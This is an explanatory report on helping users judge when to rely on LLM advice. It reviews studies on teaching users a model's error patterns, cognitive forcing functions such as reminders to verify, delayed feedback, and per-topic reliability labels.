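Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, examined why the rules failed for the language model. They suggest that the earlier team was wrong to measure how many questions people got right with the AI's help, because someone could learn that GPT-3.5 is bad at moral puzzles and still not know the answer to one. So Stringham and colleagues taught the same rules but asked people only whether they would use the AI for each question.

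Twenty people judged 20 questions, studied the rules and judged the same questions again. Eighteen of them got better at predicting when the AI would fail (p = 0.0009). People without a graduate-level background in computer science improved by 20 percentage points, and the others by 11.

Results varied a lot by topic. Accuracy rose from 60% to 92% on elementary maths but fell from 64% to 12% on moral scenarios and from 50% to 8% on machine learning. People seem to have applied rules to questions the rules didn't fit. An interface that identified the topic and showed the right warning would spare users from having to decide which rule applies.

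The study had no untaught control group, so some of the improvement could come from seeing the questions twice. The participants were doctoral students in language technology and their friends, and ordinary users might learn much less. Stringham and colleagues had first tried paid online workers, but even after rewriting the instructions, they trusted only two of six workers to have understood the task.

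Teaching also depends on the model having weaknesses simple enough to teach. Stringham and colleagues measure this with coverage, which is the share of the model's errors that a rule accounts for, and the error ratio, which is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of right ones within the group the rule describes. For the tax questions in the example, coverage is 6 out of 10, or 60%, and the error ratio is 6/14, or 0.43. That is just below the 0.5 they required, though they accept that a lower bar may suit riskier subjects.

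On a set of school maths problems sorted by skill, GPT-3.5 had five skills above the threshold, which covered 37.6% of its errors. The stronger GPT-4o had only one, which covered 11.2%, so a user who learned that rule perfectly would still be unprepared for the rest. There may therefore be less to teach users about better models within a subject, though large gaps between subjects remain. For example, users of a model such as Claude Fable 5 could simply be told not to rely on it to count things in pictures.

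General training about AI is a weaker substitute for telling users where a system is reliable. NEJM Clinician, a publication for doctors, describes a trial in which 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of AI training diagnosed six invented patients and could consult ChatGPT. Those who got suggestions with deliberate errors scored significantly lower than those who got correct ones. The trial had no untrained physicians for comparison, so the training may have helped somewhat, but it did not fully protect them. In the experiment by Biswas and colleagues, people who scored higher on a test of AI literacy started with higher expectations of the AI.

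### Answering first

Other designs make users think before they accept the system's answer, without giving them new information about the system. Researchers call these cognitive forcing functions. A product can have users give their own answer first, delay the AI's answer, or prompt them to say why the AI might be wrong.

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, had 400 Americans answer two hard logic questions from a law-school admission test and estimate the number of beans in two jars. Participants answered alone, saw advice from GPT-4o that could be right or wrong, and answered again. One group saw ordinary advice. A second also saw a reminder to verify it, and a third saw uncertain words highlighted in red or pink. A fourth saw the reasoning without the final answer, which they had to work out themselves.

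The table shows how often people switched on the logic questions when the advice contradicted their first answer.

| Advice | Switched to right advice | Switched to wrong advice | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 66% | 56% | 10 points |
| With a reminder to verify | 71% | 44% | 27 points |
| With uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% | 14 points |
| Without the final answer | 58% | 37% | 21 points |

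All three designs made people accept fewer wrong answers, but two also seemed to make them accept fewer right ones. If those estimates are correct, withholding the final answer would help only when more than about 30% of the advice that contradicts the user is wrong.

The reminder did best, which is surprising for a general warning. It was the only design that significantly improved the ratio between the two rates (p = 0.04). But a common correction for testing three designs would require a p-value below 0.017, and the reminder had no such effect on the bean estimates. Participants were told not to look anything up, so they couldn't follow the reminder. Perhaps it made them reread the reasoning instead.

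In *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026) concluded from a randomized trial that such warnings do not work in medical decision-making. The review *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes another intervention that lowered people's general trust in AI but did not reduce the effect of its false statements on their reasoning. The result for the reminder therefore needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

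Everyone in the experiment by Bo and colleagues answered before seeing any advice, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of doing so. Even after answering first, people who saw ordinary advice switched to wrong answers more than half the time. Across all four groups, people's confidence on the logic questions rose more after a bad decision about the advice than after a good one (p = 0.02).

Making people think about advice takes more of their time and can make them like the advice less. When the advice on the jars left out the final number, participants spent nearly twice as long on it, relative to the time they had spent on their own estimate. They also rated the advice less helpful in all three modified versions. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) describes the same trade-off in earlier research, where the designs that reduced overreliance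 the most were often the ones people found frustrating or cumbersome.

Thinking harder also helps only people who have some relevant knowledge or skill. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people solved 24.6% of a set of visual puzzles alone and 53.5% to 60.5% with an AI. When the AI was wrong, they recovered from its mistake 16.2% of the time if its answer came with an LLM's explanation and 37.5% of the time if it came with a probability, though the differences between designs were not quite significant (p = 0.055). The tenant could write down her own guess about the deadline, but if she has never read the law, she will learn very little from comparing her guess with the chatbot's answer.

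### Prompts at the right moment

Users may soon stop noticing a reminder that appears under every answer. Bo and colleagues warn of alarm fatigue, in which people learn to ignore warnings that are usually unfounded. Their participants saw the reminder only four times. In the grammar and tax example, a reminder on every answer would be unnecessary 90 times out of 100. A reminder on tax answers alone would appear 20 times and be justified 6 times.

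A product could also respond to what the user is doing. The review of AI advisers describes a study of 77 people who worked with an LLM that gave them plausible false information. Those who relied on it too much often copied whole paragraphs and failed to read the task carefully. An interface could prompt users to verify tax advice when they copy a whole paragraph of it, though this would also interrupt people who have already checked it.

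### When the truth comes out later

The students in Jones and colleagues' study seemed to need the correct answers to learn which assistant was reliable, and some products can provide such answers later. For example, a tax assistant could save its advice and show it next to the tax office's decision when the decision arrives.

*Missing Pieces* (2024) studied gig drivers who used a tool that estimated their earnings and then found out what they actually earned. How much they planned to rely on the tool afterwards depended on how accurate its estimate had seemed. Their general trust in the tool had no significant effect. These were only stated plans, but they suggest that people use delayed feedback when it concerns their own money.

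Such a record could be misleading for a chatbot because users never discover some of its mistakes. Suppose the assistant gets 6 of 20 tax answers wrong, and three of those lead the owner to miss deductions that the tax office doesn't point out. Her record would show 17 right answers out of 20 (85%) instead of 14 (70%).

Biswas and colleagues suggest showing a running score during a session, such as 8 out of 10 factual answers verified, along with the number of examples behind it, but they did not test this. With only ten answers, a score of 8 is compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from about 44% to 97%. If all ten answers are about grammar, the score could also make the owner too confident in the system's answers about tax.

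### Keeping the figures current

A new release can make the accuracy figures for each subject wrong. Suppose an update raises the assistant's accuracy on tax to 90% but lowers it on grammar to 85%. An owner who follows the old figures still checks her 20 tax answers and finds 2 mistakes, but she accepts 12 grammar mistakes instead of 4. GPT-6.2 Sol's coding score is an example of such a drop.

The company can rerun its test questions before each release and change the labels on the same day, as Cabrera and colleagues propose. It can't update what users remember from a lesson, which is a reason to put the figure next to the answer and reserve lessons for weaknesses that have lasted through several releases.

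A reliability label can be too broad. If an assistant is right 90% of the time on tax deadlines and 50% on exemptions, a label of 70% for tax would hide that difference, just as one overall figure would hide the difference between tax and grammar. Narrower labels would be more informative, but the company would need more test questions and users would have more to read.

### Whether users read them and companies publish them

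Many users would ignore the labels. Kim and colleagues' participants opened links about a quarter of the time. If the business owner checked her tax answers at that rate, she would find between one and two of the six mistakes and still accept more than eight errors in total. The label would help more if the product acted on it, for example by placing the relevant tax rule above the answer, so that the owner sees it without opening anything.

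Companies also have a commercial reason to leave the labels out. In *AI companies have stopped warning you that their chatbots aren't doctors*, O'Donnell quotes Pat Pataranutaporn, an MIT researcher who thinks companies may be dropping medical disclaimers to win trust as they compete for users. The lower helpfulness ratings in Bo and colleagues' experiment suggest that such companies are right about what users like. But Cabrera and colleagues found that warnings about weak areas did not significantly change how much people trusted the AI, how helpful they found it or whether they wanted to use it again. Their groups were small, but a specific warning may put people off less than a general one.

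An organization that offers a chatbot to its clients may have more reason to be open about its reliability, since it has to deal with the complaints when the advice is wrong. Outsiders can also measure reliability without the company's help. A tenants' advice organization could ask each popular chatbot 200 questions about its state's housing law and publish the scores. If a chatbot got 70% of them right, the margin of error would be about six percentage points, which is small enough for tenants to judge from the score whether they should look up the statute.
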